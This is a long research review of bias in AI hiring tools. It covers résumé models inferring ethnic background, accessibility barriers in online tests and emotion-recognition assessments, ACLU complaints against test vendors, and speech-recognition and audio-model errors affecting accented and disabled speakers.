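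Nine models then read one résumé at a time, without a job description. Each had to name one of the five groups or answer that it could not tell, and could quote up to two phrases as evidence. On average, the models named the group that the text was written to suggest in 75.7% of cases. Every model was right every time when the reference was explicit, but with the subtlest hints the rate ranged from 8.6% for the weakest model to 69% for the strongest.

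The models identified a broad ethnic or cultural group, not an applicant's name, birthplace, immigration status or disability. A person with a Vietnamese background may have been born in Sydney, and First Nations Australians are not immigrants. The 75.7% figure depends on the researchers' mix of explicit and subtle cues, so it cannot be used to estimate how often a model would guess correctly from real résumés. Even with subtle cues, the models tended to name a group rather than indicate uncertainty, so an applicant could face bias against a group they do not belong to.

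A model can also recognise a candidate's group without penalising it. In Chen and Xiao's scoring test, minority and Anglo candidates received almost the same scores. Their shortlisting test could reveal little because most models shortlisted everybody. Tan and colleagues found unequal outcomes, but in another country and with languages left visible. Together, the studies provide strong evidence that anonymised résumés still reveal background, but mixed evidence that language models act on it.

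Software can delete a language field by rule, but the remaining clues are spread across sentences about volunteering, clubs and interests, so removing them may also remove evidence of real skills. When Chen and Xiao made models choose between a résumé with a section on such activities and the same résumé without it, the models usually chose the fuller version, even when it signalled a minority background. An applicant who cut the section to hide her background might therefore do worse, at least against people who kept theirs.

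Another approach is to give the ranking software less information. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit by staff of the recruitment company ManpowerGroup. In the system they tested, a language model extracts each candidate's role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domains, and a second model ranks candidates by how closely these details match the job. The auditors made nine versions of each of 100 invented candidates for five jobs, adding combinations of signals such as a disability, Arabic as a second language or a long commute. Changes in scores and shortlists stayed within their tolerance for every version, though measures of rank stability and ranking quality gave some borderline results.

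The extract has no field for health or employment dates, which probably helps. But the test does not rule out bias through proxies. Every version changed at least two traits at once, so opposite effects could have cancelled out. The researchers also kept skills and experience fixed, so they did not test the effect of an employment gap or a foreign degree, and a foreign degree would still appear in the education field.

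### Splitting a group difference into two paths

If software gives one group lower scores, the difference may come partly from qualifications and partly from proxies for group membership. *PopResume* (Yu, Park and Moon, 2026) presents a method to separate the two. They used US population data to build 60,884 fictional résumés for five occupations, preserving the real relationships between gender, race, education, experience, names and places. Most résumé experiments break those relationships by giving every group the same qualifications.

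The method sorts the contents of a résumé into two sets. Education and years of experience go on a qualifications path, while name and home state go on a proxy path. The total difference between two groups is then:

total difference = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

To estimate the effect through qualifications, the researchers calculate how men's average score would change if their education and experience shifted from the pattern found among women to the pattern found among men. They do this once with names and states typical of women and once with those typical of men, then average the results. They estimate the proxy effect the same way, changing names and states instead, and count whatever remains as the direct effect.

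For accountants and auditors scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results for men relative to women were:

| Path | Effect on men's scores, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Direct | +5.3 |
| Through education and experience | +2.0 |
| Through name and state | −6.2 |
| Total | +1.1 |

An auditor who compared only average scores would see a gap of about one point and might not look further. That gap combines effects that are several times larger but partly cancel each other out.

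Yu and colleagues tested 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait. The qualifications and proxy effects were both statistically significant in 53 of them. In six others, the direct and indirect effects were significant but cancelled out, leaving a total effect indistinguishable from zero.

The résumés in this example never stated anyone's gender, so the model could respond to gender only through other details on the page. Yu and colleagues conclude that it inferred gender from details such as names. However, they reduced first names to broad categories for their calculation, so the direct effect may include some influence of individual names that should be counted under the proxy path.

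The study covers only gender and race, but the same method could apply to disability or foreign background. An auditor would first have to classify each fact as a qualification or a proxy. In the invented payroll example, the entire 20-point difference in pass rates comes from employment gaps, so the auditor would attribute all 20 points either to qualifications or to discrimination by proxy, depending on how they classified the gaps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is only one plausible choice and may differ between jobs and countries.

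### Whether a gap or a foreign degree is a qualification

The bookkeeper's eight months away from work mean eight months less experience, and total experience belongs on the qualifications path for most jobs. But if the software ranks her below an applicant with the same total experience and no break, it is penalising the gap itself, and the employer needs a separate reason for that.

The usual reason is that skills go out of date. Employers in the research for *Hidden Workers* believed that people with more recent experience were likely to have better professional skills. This is plausible in payroll, where tax rates and software change, but less so in work that changes slowly. A fixed six-month limit also takes no account of the job or of how much experience came before the gap.

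There is little evidence on whether people with employment gaps perform worse, and Guey and colleagues know of no published study that has established it either way. Fuller and colleagues asked executives to compare hidden workers with other staff on six qualities, including productivity and attendance. About 60% of companies that had hired more than 40 hidden workers in the past year rated them better on each quality, compared with 30% to 35% of companies that had hired none. These are opinions about a much broader group than people with gaps. The companies with experience had also chosen whom to hire, and those with good results were presumably more likely to keep hiring. Even so, the ratings do not support automatically rejecting people with gaps.

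An employer may also worry that someone who was ill once will be absent again. That is a real business concern, but it treats the gap as a proxy for the person's health. Short tenures raise the same problem. They may suggest that a person will leave soon, which is expensive for the employer, or they may reflect illness, temporary contracts or a work permit tied to one job.

Recent experience can count as a qualification if the employer can show that the job depends on it. A general filter for six-month employment gaps should be treated as a proxy for disability or foreign background, because it rejects people without checking whether their skills have declined. A short payroll exercise would be a better measure of a payroll applicant's current skills than the dates on a résumé.

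A foreign degree is easier than an employment gap to separate into qualification and proxy. Its level and content are qualifications, and the country where it was earned is a proxy for foreign background unless the job depends on local knowledge. Employers also have a stronger case for considering where a degree was earned than for considering a gap. Some professions require a local licence by law, a bookkeeper trained abroad may never have studied local tax rules, and a recruiter may have no quick way to judge an unfamiliar university.

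Unfamiliarity with a university or employer is a lack of information about the applicant, but software can easily turn it into a low score. A parser may not recognise the institution and leave the education field blank, or a model may give more weight to universities and employers that appear often in its training data. Fuller and colleagues asked hidden workers about barriers that included their host country not recognising their qualifications.

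Official recognition of a foreign diploma can help show why software gives an applicant a lower score. Suppose the bookkeeper has a certificate stating that her diploma is equivalent to a local one, and has passed a course in local payroll rules. If the software reads both documents and her score rises to match that of a locally trained applicant, the earlier difference came from missing information about her qualifications. If her score stays lower, the software is probably marking her down because of the country.

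The relevance of a language depends even more on the vacancy. Arabic is a qualification for a job with Arabic-speaking clients, but it should make no difference to the score for a payroll job done entirely in English. Software that ranks the bookkeeper lower for that job because she lists Arabic is penalising her for her background. Her written English is a separate matter, because some jobs do require good written English.

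## Online tests, games and forms, and the barriers they pose to disabled applicants

An online test can let someone with an employment gap show what she can do, but disabled applicants can fail it for reasons unrelated to the job.

Some disabled applicants cannot operate an online test. For example, a blind person's screen reader, which reads on-screen text aloud, is useless in a game made of moving pictures. Others complete the test easily, but their scores reflect a disability more than their ability to do the job. Burrows (2026) writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question under US civil rights law for any screening device is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" She formerly chaired the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces that law.

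Extra time or keyboard controls can make a test usable. According to *Accessibility and Candidate Accommodations*, a help page from the test company Testlify, such adjustments should not change the capability being measured. They will therefore not help much if the disability affects that capability, as autism often affects reading faces. In that case, the employer has to drop the test or show that the job needs the skill.

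### Seventeen disabled people try the tests

For *Screened Out*, Luria, Scherer and colleagues (2024) watched 17 disabled people attempt the kinds of test employers use. They did the research for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US digital rights group. Eleven participants were seeking or likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. Seven of the 17 had cognitive disabilities, seven had vision disabilities and six had difficulty walking. Many had more than one disability.

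Between November 2023 and May 2024, the participants tried up to eight simulated assessments on two test-preparation websites, then described the experience in an interview. A researcher helped them find each test but did not help them take it.

Most blind and low-vision participants reported that their screen readers could not interpret the tests. In one attention game, players had to judge in rapid succession whether pictures pointed left or right, and only one participant with a vision disability could complete it. A colour-blind participant found no way to change the colours. One blind participant got through a balloon-inflating game by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks, which takes more skill with a screen reader than many applicants have.

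One website had a setting that gave applicants 25% more time, and the other offered no specific accommodations. A deaf participant wanted instructions in American Sign Language because English was a second language for them, so captions alone would not have solved the problem.

Nine of the 17 could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one, meaning that at least 95% of the comparison group did better. The same 16 people had trouble with a single arithmetic game, which seven could not complete and on which nine scored below the fifth percentile. The total therefore depends heavily on one badly suited test. Some low scores would also occur by chance. If scores on eight tests were unrelated, about a third of ordinary test-takers would fall below the fifth percentile on at least one.

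In the arithmetic game, though, nine of the ten people who finished scored in the bottom 5%, which chance does not explain. Players had to find and click on equations moving around the screen, so the game also tested eyesight, aim and speed. One participant with a brain injury said that trying to get through the assessments felt like a test of "how disabled are you?"

The study had no non-disabled comparison group. Most people may do badly on their first attempt at the game, or the website's percentiles may come from users who had practised. Luria and colleagues also could not confirm that the practice tests matched the versions sold to employers. Their study is good evidence of how these barriers work, but not of how many applicants face them. About a third of participants in workplace technology research by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB) had difficulty accessing job applications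 and screening tests, which suggests that the problem is common.

Forms and chatbots can exclude people for the same reasons. A date field that responds only to a mouse would stop the bookkeeper, whose illness limits the use of her hands. Luria and colleagues did not test chatbots, but one that closes after two minutes without a message would cut her off while she typed. A screen reader may also not announce a chatbot's new messages to a blind applicant.

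Online tests can allow screen readers by default. The US Office of Personnel Management's *Reasonable Accommodation for USA Hire Assessments* tells applicants that they can use one on the office's unsupervised tests without requesting an accommodation.

### An emotion-recognition test, step by step

In October 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union (2026), a civil rights organization known as the ACLU, announced a complaint against Criteria Corporation, which sells hiring tests. With its Northern California affiliate, it asked the state's Civil Rights Department to investigate. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a 20-minute test of emotional intelligence. According to the vendor's help page, Criteria Corp's *Emotify*, applicants complete three tasks:

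1. In Matching Faces, the applicant sees a face and a word for an emotion, and has three seconds to indicate whether they match. There are 30 rounds.
2. In Emotional Ties, the applicant reads about everyday situations and predicts the emotions that will follow. There are 10 rounds of up to a minute each.
3. In Emotions in Action, the applicant picks the most effective way to manage an emotion in a short scenario. There are 14 rounds of up to a minute each.

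The software combines the results into one score and converts it to a percentile, which compares the applicant with earlier test-takers. The employer also receives a label, ranging from "Far Below Average" to "Far Above Average", and a description of how the applicant is likely to behave at work.

Matching Faces takes at most 90 seconds and measures the ability to perceive emotions. In each round, an applicant has to see the face, read the word, compare them and respond. The bookkeeper might judge every face correctly and still lose points because she reads English slowly or cannot tap quickly. Criteria Corp's *Making Time Adjustments to Accommodate Accessibility Needs* lists Emotify among the tests that can be given with extra time, which would help her. Extra time would not help a blind applicant, and would probably do little for an autistic applicant who does not read feelings from still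 photographs.

In a request for an investigation, the ACLU alleges that Emotify closely mirrors clinical diagnostic tests for autism and may therefore screen out qualified autistic people. It also argues that giving such a test before a conditional job offer is likely an unlawful medical inquiry.

The announcement does not name the diagnostic tests, but the ACLU's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024), which concerns the testing company Aon, describes one that resembles Matching Faces. Clinicians use this test, the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in autism assessments. People taking it interpret mental states from photographs of the eye region.

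The resemblance is a good reason to compare autistic and non-autistic applicants' Emotify scores, but the ACLU's announcement does not include that comparison. Luria and colleagues had participants take a similar test, naming the emotions in still images, and the 15 people who completed it averaged 31.2 out of 100. Autistic participants said the test gave a wrong impression of them because in real situations they use the social context to work out how someone feels.

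### Criteria's evidence for Emotify

The announcement includes no response from Criteria Corp. The company's product page, *Emotify*, describes the test as job-relevant and "extensively validated", and its information brief for employers, also titled *Emotify* (2020), gives the details.

According to the brief, Emotify scores are fairly stable. When 322 people took the test twice, about two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Overall scores also correlated at 0.57 with an established test of emotional understanding, so Emotify seems to measure much the same thing as other emotional intelligence tests.

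Emotify's link to work is much weaker. Among 931 people, the correlation between Emotify scores and self-reported conflict at work was −0.19, and the correlation with difficulty getting through stressful events was −0.12. Squaring these correlations shows that the scores account for less than 4% of the variation in reported conflict and less than 2% in reported difficulty with stressful events, although Criteria calls such correlations strong. People's own reports of conflict are also a poor substitute for their managers' ratings or records of their work. In the brief, Criteria refers employers to case studies for further evidence and mentions outside research linking emotional intelligence to performance in several occupations.

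In another sample, Criteria compared scores on Emotions in Action with the stress section of a questionnaire about depression, anxiety and stress, and again found a weak correlation (−0.13). This is an awkward way to validate a hiring test, because a stronger negative correlation would count as better evidence for the test but would also mean lower scores for people under psychological strain, some of whom have a mental health disability.

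The brief includes no results for disabled people, so it neither supports nor refutes the ACLU's allegation. Criteria recommends Emotify especially for managers, sales staff and customer service workers, whose jobs plausibly depend on reading other people. On the help page, Criteria also calls it "appropriate for any role", which is harder to defend. An employer hiring someone to run payroll would need its own evidence that judging a face in three seconds matters for that job.

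### Aon's personality test and autism questionnaires

In a 2024 complaint, the ACLU asked the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, to investigate Aon's marketing and sale of hiring assessments. Aon says it administers more than 30 million assessments a year.

ADEPT-15, an online personality test, scores 15 traits, including Awareness, Liveliness and Positivity. Applicants see two statements at a time and must choose the one they agree with more, then indicate how strongly they agree. They cannot choose both or skip the question. An algorithm uses their answers to select the next pair.

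The ACLU compared statements from Aon's ADEPT-15 with statements in questionnaires that clinicians use to help identify autism. An autistic applicant remembered one ADEPT-15 statement as "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face." The Autism Spectrum Quotient has a positively worded statement about the same ability. Another ADEPT-15 statement is about doing better when things are consistent and predictable, and the autism questionnaire has one about preferring to do things the same way repeatedly.

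Similar wording is weak evidence on its own, since ordinary personality tests also ask about sociability and routine. The ACLU's stronger evidence is a 2019 meta-analysis of the "Big Five" personality traits, on which Aon based ten of the test's 15 traits. Autism correlated with lower extraversion, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness, and with higher neuroticism. These differences very likely affect at least some ADEPT-15 scores, but the ACLU had no ADEPT-15 results for autistic applicants as a group, so the size of any disadvantage is unknown.

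Aon markets the test as fair and designed to minimise differences by disability status. In one case study, the company reported similar pass rates for candidates who disclosed a disability and those who did not. But an average across all disabilities can hide a low pass rate for autistic people, and the comparison group includes anyone who kept a disability private.

According to the ACLU, Aon's 166 pages of technical documentation describe only one step to prevent disability discrimination. Outside lawyers reviewed the statements, and Aon reworded or removed those with terms such as "seeing" and "hearing". This might make the wording fairer to blind and deaf applicants, but it does not address whether a low Liveliness score reflects autism or depression.

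The documentation also gives reason to doubt the scores. When people retook ADEPT-15 after two weeks, the correlation between their two sets of scores was below 0.7 for ten of the 15 traits. Aon recommends on its own blog that employers accept no less than 0.7. The lowest correlation was 0.44, for Awareness, which covers emotional intelligence. An applicant could be rejected because of an Awareness score that would have been quite different two weeks later.

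### Scoring faces and watching for cheating

Some video interview systems also score an applicant's face. The software typically locates points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, compares the pattern with labelled examples and assigns an emotion. This works only if a given expression reflects the same emotion in everyone.

Luria and colleagues used software that gave each recorded answer one of six labels. Fourteen participants recorded nine answers each, and the software labelled only two of the 126 answers "happy". Both came from the same person, whose other seven answers it labelled "disgust". Overall, 40% of the labels were "neutral", 18% "angry" and 17% "surprise". One participant had had facial reconstruction after a shotgun injury and could not really smile or frown. Another pointed out that blind people might not know how to keep smiling for a camera.

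The study had no non-disabled participants, so it cannot show that disability caused these labels. The software may label anyone who is concentrating as angry, which would make it a poor hiring tool for all applicants, not only disabled ones.

The German broadcaster BR tested how a video tool's personality scores changed with appearance. IHRB's *The hidden disability bias in AI-powered recruitment* (2026) recounts that one woman lost 10 points when she wore glasses and gained 20 when she wore a headscarf. The experiment involved one person and did not test disability, but it suggests that a hearing aid or a facial difference could also change a score. Aon told customers that its video tool, vidAssess-AI, did not score visual cues because the technology was not yet advanced enough to avoid introducing bias.

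Automated proctoring, which monitors applicants for cheating during a test, relies on similar signals. The software may use a webcam and microphone to detect when someone looks away, moves out of view or has another person talking in the room. A blind applicant may not look at the screen, and their screen reader may be mistaken for another person. Someone with low vision may lean out of view to read enlarged text. Software designed around people who sit still can also flag tics, tremors and fidgeting.

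A test-monitoring system can have a low overall error rate and still wrongly flag disabled applicants often. For example, a system that flags the 2% of test-takers who look away most may flag a blind applicant every time. If the employer treats a flag as evidence of dishonesty, that applicant may be worse off than someone who failed the test.

There is little evidence on proctoring in hiring. The ACLU alleges that AI video and proctoring tools like those Criteria sells can perform worse for disabled applicants, but its announcement gives no error rates. The vendor Testlify lists modified proctoring settings as a possible accommodation, but an applicant can ask for them only if she knows what the software monitors.

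*Surveilling Suitability* (Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports related concerns from focus groups and interviews with 19 disabled people. Participants felt that AI interviews favoured conventional characteristics, intruded on their privacy and left them knowing less than the employer. These accounts help explain why someone might abandon an application, but they do not measure how often the software misjudges people.

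### The case for standardised tests

Without tests, employers would rely more on interviews, which can also exclude disabled people. In the ACLU's announcement, Colin Killick of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network says employers routinely reject well-qualified autistic people for not making eye contact or small talk. *Autism and the Case Against Job Interviews* argues that unstructured interviews, in which employers ask applicants different questions or score them without a fixed standard, are a poor way to identify the best candidate, especially among autistic people.

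A standardised test gives everyone the same kind of task and scores it by a fixed rule. An employer can compare results between groups and check the test's predictive validity, meaning whether high scorers later do better at work. Cognitive tests have long been popular for these reasons, but the evidence for them has weakened. Luria and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sackett and others, which found that researchers had for decades substantially overestimated how well these tests predict performance ratings.

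Some evidence supports newer games. *Game based assessments of cognitive ability in recruitment* (Leutner, Codreanu and colleagues, 2023) analysed 11,574 completions of one game-based test. Some of the researchers were employees of HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. The paper reported a correlation of 0.5 as evidence that the games measured cognitive ability, and a correlation of 0.68 between repeated attempts. Neither figure measures how well the games predict job performance or whether disabled people can play them.

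The best evidence against rejecting all games is *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021). It compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 college-graduate job seekers from the general population on games designed to measure cognitive ability. The two groups performed similarly, with some small differences. Willis worked for HireVue, so an independent replication would be useful.

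This result complicates the ACLU's complaint about another Aon product, gridChallenge, in which applicants memorise the position and order of shapes while solving small puzzles. The ACLU expects autistic people to do worse because meta-analyses have found that they score lower on working memory. Willis and colleagues tested different games, so their finding does not show that Aon's are fair. But it suggests that a game with little social content can be fair to autistic applicants, even if the same format excludes people who cannot see it. Employers therefore need evidence for each test and each kind of disability, rather than a single pass rate for all disabled applicants.

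Remote testing can be an advantage. Some participants in *Screened Out* found it less stressful to take part from home, or liked having time to prepare before recording an answer. Others found it hard to speak to a camera with no one responding.

*Autism and the Case Against Job Interviews* proposes job simulations as an alternative that is no less effective and no more expensive than interviews. In a payroll simulation, applicants could correct errors in a spreadsheet. The bookkeeper could use her own keyboard and settings, and her score would depend on her payroll knowledge, not on how well she reads faces or catches moving equations. If the job has tight deadlines, the employer could base the time limit on the real payroll schedule and adjust it for the equipment she would use at work.

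## Speech recognition in interviews: accents and speech disabilities

A bookkeeper might easily correct a payroll spreadsheet but still have to explain her work aloud to a camera in her second language. If software transcribes her answer and then scores the transcript, any word it gets wrong is scored as if she had said it.

Speech recognition makes more errors for many non-native speakers, and far more for some people who stammer or are deaf. It is much less clear that those errors lower interview scores. The most direct study found no meaningful effect for non-native speakers, but it did not compare people with and without speech disabilities.

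### From recording to score

In Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally*, Allison Koenecke, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, says many Fortune 100 companies use HireVue, an interview platform that can transcribe and score recorded answers. HireVue published an unusually detailed account of its system in 2022. Sheard (2025), in *Algorithm-facilitated discrimination*, analysed that account alongside interviews with 23 people in Australia, most of them recruiters. The system works as follows:

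1. The applicant records spoken answers to set questions.
2. Speech recognition software from an outside company turns the recording into text. It learned from more than 50,000 hours of speech that people had transcribed.
3. A language model represents the meaning of the text as numbers.
4. A scoring model uses those numbers to estimate how experts would rate the answer. HireVue based it on expert ratings of about 30,000 interviews, covering 15 competencies.
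5. The employer receives the scores.

Some vendors used to score faces as well. Many of them switched to scoring transcripts after legal action and scientific criticism of facial analysis, so transcript accuracy now matters more.

Foreign applicants may also be at a disadvantage in the fourth step. In the rated interviews, 78% of applicants were from North America and only 5% from Asia, so the scoring model was trained on few examples of how people from other regions answer.

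### Why one wrong word can matter more than four

Word error rate counts every wrong, missing or added word equally, however much the error changes the meaning. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

Suppose the interview question is how the bookkeeper would handle an email asking her to change an employee's bank details. She gives a 20-word answer, and two speech recognition systems transcribe it:

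| Version | Text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | I can't change bank details from an email alone. I always phone the employee first, using the number on file. | |
| System A | I can change bank details from an email alone. I always phone the employee first, using the number on file. | 1/20 = 5% |
| System B | I can't change bank detail from email alone. I always phone employee first, using number on file. | 4/20 = 20% |

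A low error rate does not guarantee that a transcript preserves the meaning of an answer. System A's single error made a sensible precaution against fraud read as a security risk, while any payroll manager would still understand System B's transcript despite its four errors. The difference between "can" and "can't" often depends on a faint final consonant, which some non-native speakers barely pronounce.

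*Beyond WER* (2026) points out that few studies of accented speech report how many names and other specific terms are transcribed correctly, though these words carry the most information in language learners' speech. Non-native learners also use fillers such as "um" more than twice as often as native speakers. In one test that the paper cites, OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper correctly transcribed only 56% of disfluent words, which include fillers. Omitting an "um" probably does an applicant no harm, but transcribing a half-finished word as a different word might.

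### Error rates for non-native accents

HireVue reported an average word error rate of less than 10% for English speakers in the United States, according to Sheard. For non-native speakers, the rate ranged from 12% to 22% depending on their country of origin, and was highest for speakers from China. HireVue did not disclose which other countries it had tested. In a 200-word answer, 22% means 44 errors, compared with fewer than 20 for the average US speaker.

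The company defended its figures by comparing them with those of other services, whose error rates for speakers from China could reach 45%. It estimated that human transcribers get 5% to 10% of words wrong, but said they would be too slow and expensive for millions of answers.

These figures are from 2022. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the gap had since closed. It ran 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings that the systems' developers had not used in their own tests. In each set, it compared a standard US or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate.

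The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English. It shrank reliably over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, the system that did best on Vietnamese English still had a gap of 10 points. Results for some accents got much worse from one generation of systems to the next, by as much as 65 points, while results for mainstream US English stayed good.

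Metzger and colleagues picked the worst-served accent in each set, so these gaps are larger than a typical non-native speaker would face. The gaps also affect native speakers with less favoured accents, such as the Irish. But the study shows that an employer can't assume a newer system is better for its applicants.

Part of the reason may be that developers often don't test their systems on different accents. Metzger and colleagues counted 61 evaluations in the developers' technical reports, and only 12 took any account of accent diversity. Three systems had no such evaluation, including Omnilingual, which Meta released in November 2025. A developer that does not test an accent can make its system worse at recognising that accent without noticing.

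Error rates for a single accent can be far higher than HireVue's figures. Dahal and Dahal (2026), in *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested open-source systems and found error rates of 38% to 55%. The systems' developers report 2% to 4% on LibriSpeech, a standard test made from audiobook recordings. Some of that difference is probably due to recording quality rather than accent, since audiobooks are unusually clear.

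Results on standard tests may also be flattering for another reason. Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026), in *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, report signs that developers have optimised leading speech recognition systems for these tests. They also found that accents, emotion, background noise and ordinary conversation exposed failures that clean recordings did not. (They work for Hume AI, a voice AI company, which has an interest in showing that existing tests fall short.)

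An employer therefore needs error rates for people who speak like its own applicants and were recorded under similar conditions. Two recruiters in Sheard's study asked their vendors whether accents were a problem. Both vendors assured them that accents were not, and one described its system as "really good at understanding accents", but neither provided evidence.

### Stammering, dysarthria and deaf speech

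There is less evidence on speech disabilities, and it is older, but it shows higher error rates. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the word error rate reached 49% for people with a severe stammer. Software may transcribe a repeated sound as extra words or mistake a long pause for the end of an answer. Many people who stammer report that voice assistants cut them off mid-command. An AI-led interview that did the same would lose the rest of the answer, even if the transcript was accurate up to that point.

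Deaf people who speak often have a "deaf accent" because they cannot fully hear their own speech. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), filed against HireVue and one of its customers, cites a 2024 study by Zhao and colleagues of several speech recognition systems. The systems got roughly half of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers' words wrong, and did about ten times worse for them than for other speakers.

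The largest gap in the evidence is dysarthria, a difficulty in controlling the muscles used for speech that is often caused by cerebral palsy, a stroke or Parkinson's disease. Neither the accent tests described above nor the HireVue figures that Sheard reports cover it. Dysarthria ranges from slight slurring to speech that strangers cannot follow, so even a high average accuracy would be a poor guide to how well the software works for a particular applicant.

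Developers can reduce these errors by training systems on more varied speech, though it is unclear by how much. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite research by Apple in which targeted engineering made speech recognition significantly more accessible. They also cite a 2024 study as evidence that error rates remain unacceptably high for people who stammer even after such training.

### Whether transcription errors change scores

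A worse transcript does not necessarily lead to a worse score. Hickman, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Speech Recognition Bias in Personnel Selection*, tested the connection using two samples of 1,014 and 414 mock video interviews. They transcribed the interviews in five ways, one using human transcribers and four using speech recognition, then trained models on the different transcripts to score several qualities of the interviewees.

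The commercial speech recognition services were significantly biased in nearly every comparison the researchers made. These included second-language English speakers compared with other interviewees, people of colour with white people, and men with women. The size of the bias varied by service.

However, Hickman and colleagues found no meaningful bias when they compared the models' scores with the observed scores they were meant to reproduce. They checked whether the models matched the observed scores less closely for some groups, and whether the gap between groups' average scores was different in the models' scores.

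Biased transcripts might still produce fair scores, because a scoring model typically draws on many words at once and scattered errors may leave the overall pattern intact. Suppose a model rates how organised the bookkeeper is partly by the share of her words that relate to planning. If 10 of her 200 words do, the share is 5%. If the software drops one word in ten at random, 9 of the remaining 180 words relate to planning, and the share is still 5%.

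A model trained on flawed transcripts can also learn to rely on words that speech recognition usually gets right. An employer would lose this benefit by training a model on careful human transcripts and then using it on automatic ones.

The third reason is that Hickman and colleagues defined bias as a change in the score gap between groups. If non-native speakers' observed scores average five points lower than native speakers' and the model's scores show the same gap, transcription has added no bias by this definition. But if the observed scores were unfair to non-native speakers, the model would reproduce that unfairness. The study therefore shows that transcription errors added little bias in these interviews, not that the scores were fair.

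The result is good evidence against assuming that every accent gap in transcription becomes a gap in hiring. It is weaker evidence about three situations that matter for this topic:

- **Real applicants.** People in mock interviews have no job at stake. Real applicants may be more nervous, or record their answers on a phone in a noisy room.
- **Severe speech disabilities.** An answer can survive the loss of a few scattered words, but probably not the loss of every other word.
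- **Newer scoring models.** A language model that reads for meaning may penalise the bookkeeper heavily if "can't" becomes "can". It may also work out from her next sentence that the transcript is wrong. Nobody can tell which is more common without testing it.

An average can also hide harm to individuals. If transcription errors raise some applicants' scores and lower others', the group average can stay the same, but an applicant near the cutoff may lose an interview because of one mistranscribed word.

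Very short transcripts may be a particular problem. Sheard describes a 2020 audit of HireVue, which found that some answers had too little content to score meaningfully. HireVue then found that candidates from ethnic minorities gave short answers such as "I don't know" more often than others. The audit concerned what people said, not transcription errors, but the transcript of a full answer could also be too short to score meaningfully if the software failed to recognise most of the answer.

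Transcription errors can also affect a recruiter's opinion, whether or not they change the score. In an experiment described in *Lost in Transcription* (2026), people gave lower ratings to speakers, and to what they said, when the subtitles contained errors. The penalty was the same for speakers with standard American accents and those with other accents. But speech recognition makes more errors for the second group, so they would probably be penalised more often.

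An employer could check its own system by having people correct the transcripts of a sample of interviews and then scoring both versions. If the corrections raise the scores of applicants with strong accents or speech disabilities more than those of other applicants, transcription errors have been putting them at a disadvantage.

### Models that take in audio directly

Some newer language models process speech directly, without first turning it into text. This could avoid transcription errors, but it also gives the model information that a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's accent, tone and hesitations. A model could recognize every word correctly and still rate a candidate differently because of how she sounds.

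*VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 such models for this kind of bias, using recordings of 406 non-native English speakers, whose first languages were Arabic, French, Korean, Mandarin, Russian or Spanish. All the speakers read the same paragraph, so any systematic difference in the models' responses had to come from the voices or the recordings.

The models carried out five tasks with each recording. In the task closest to hiring, the model acted as a senior human resources manager and wrote a short review of the candidate's competence, interaction style, cultural fit and suitable pay. In the other four, it suggested hobbies, wrote a story, cast an actor and profiled a customer in a luxury shop.

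Lin and colleagues measured how much the responses varied by first language on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 100. If there were only two accents and two possible pay levels, for example, a model that recommended the higher pay for 60% of speakers with one accent and 40% of those with the other would score 20.

The average for candidate review was 2.3, the lowest of the five tasks. The others ranged from 8.3 for casting to 12.3 for suggesting hobbies. Only one model, DeSTA, showed a statistically significant accent effect in candidate review. In a second set of recordings, with 24 speakers reading many more sentences, the average was similar, at 2.0, but the effect was significant for seven of the 12 models. Accent therefore seems to have a real but small effect on candidate review.

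That is somewhat reassuring, but Lin and colleagues warn against treating a low score as proof of fairness. Most of the models described nearly every candidate as moderately competent and deserving average pay. The speakers were reading set text aloud, not answering interview questions, so the models had little basis for telling them apart. Real answers would give the models more information on which to base different ratings, and accent might have more influence.

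The test also had no native speakers in its accent comparisons. If a model marked down all non-native speakers equally, it would score 0.

Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) included native accents in *The Voice Behind the Words*, but they tested everyday requests for advice, not job interviews. They used voice cloning to produce 40 questions in six accents, with a male and a female voice for each accent, and with and without hesitations. Three audio models each answered all 960 recordings.

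When asked to transcribe speech, two of the models, OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni, had error rates between 5.8% and 9.1% across all the accents. These rates are much lower than many of those for real speech, perhaps partly because cloned voices are clear and may lose some of the original accent.

The helpfulness of the answers still differed slightly. When another language model rated each answer separately, accent had no significant overall effect. When it compared answers in pairs, those given to speakers with an Eastern European accent won 142 times and lost 192 times, not counting ties. Eighteen human judges also found the answers to Eastern European and Chinese voices less helpful than those to US voices. But they rated the answers to Indian voices highest, so they did not simply favour native accents.

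The less helpful answers tended to be short and generic, but they were just as polite. If an AI interviewer behaved this way, some applicants might get vaguer follow-up questions and have less chance to show what they know. An employer reading the transcripts for rude or hostile remarks would not notice the problem.

Asking a model to identify an accent would not reveal the problem either. The three models were right 19% of the time, barely better than guessing, and nearly always labelled the speaker as American.

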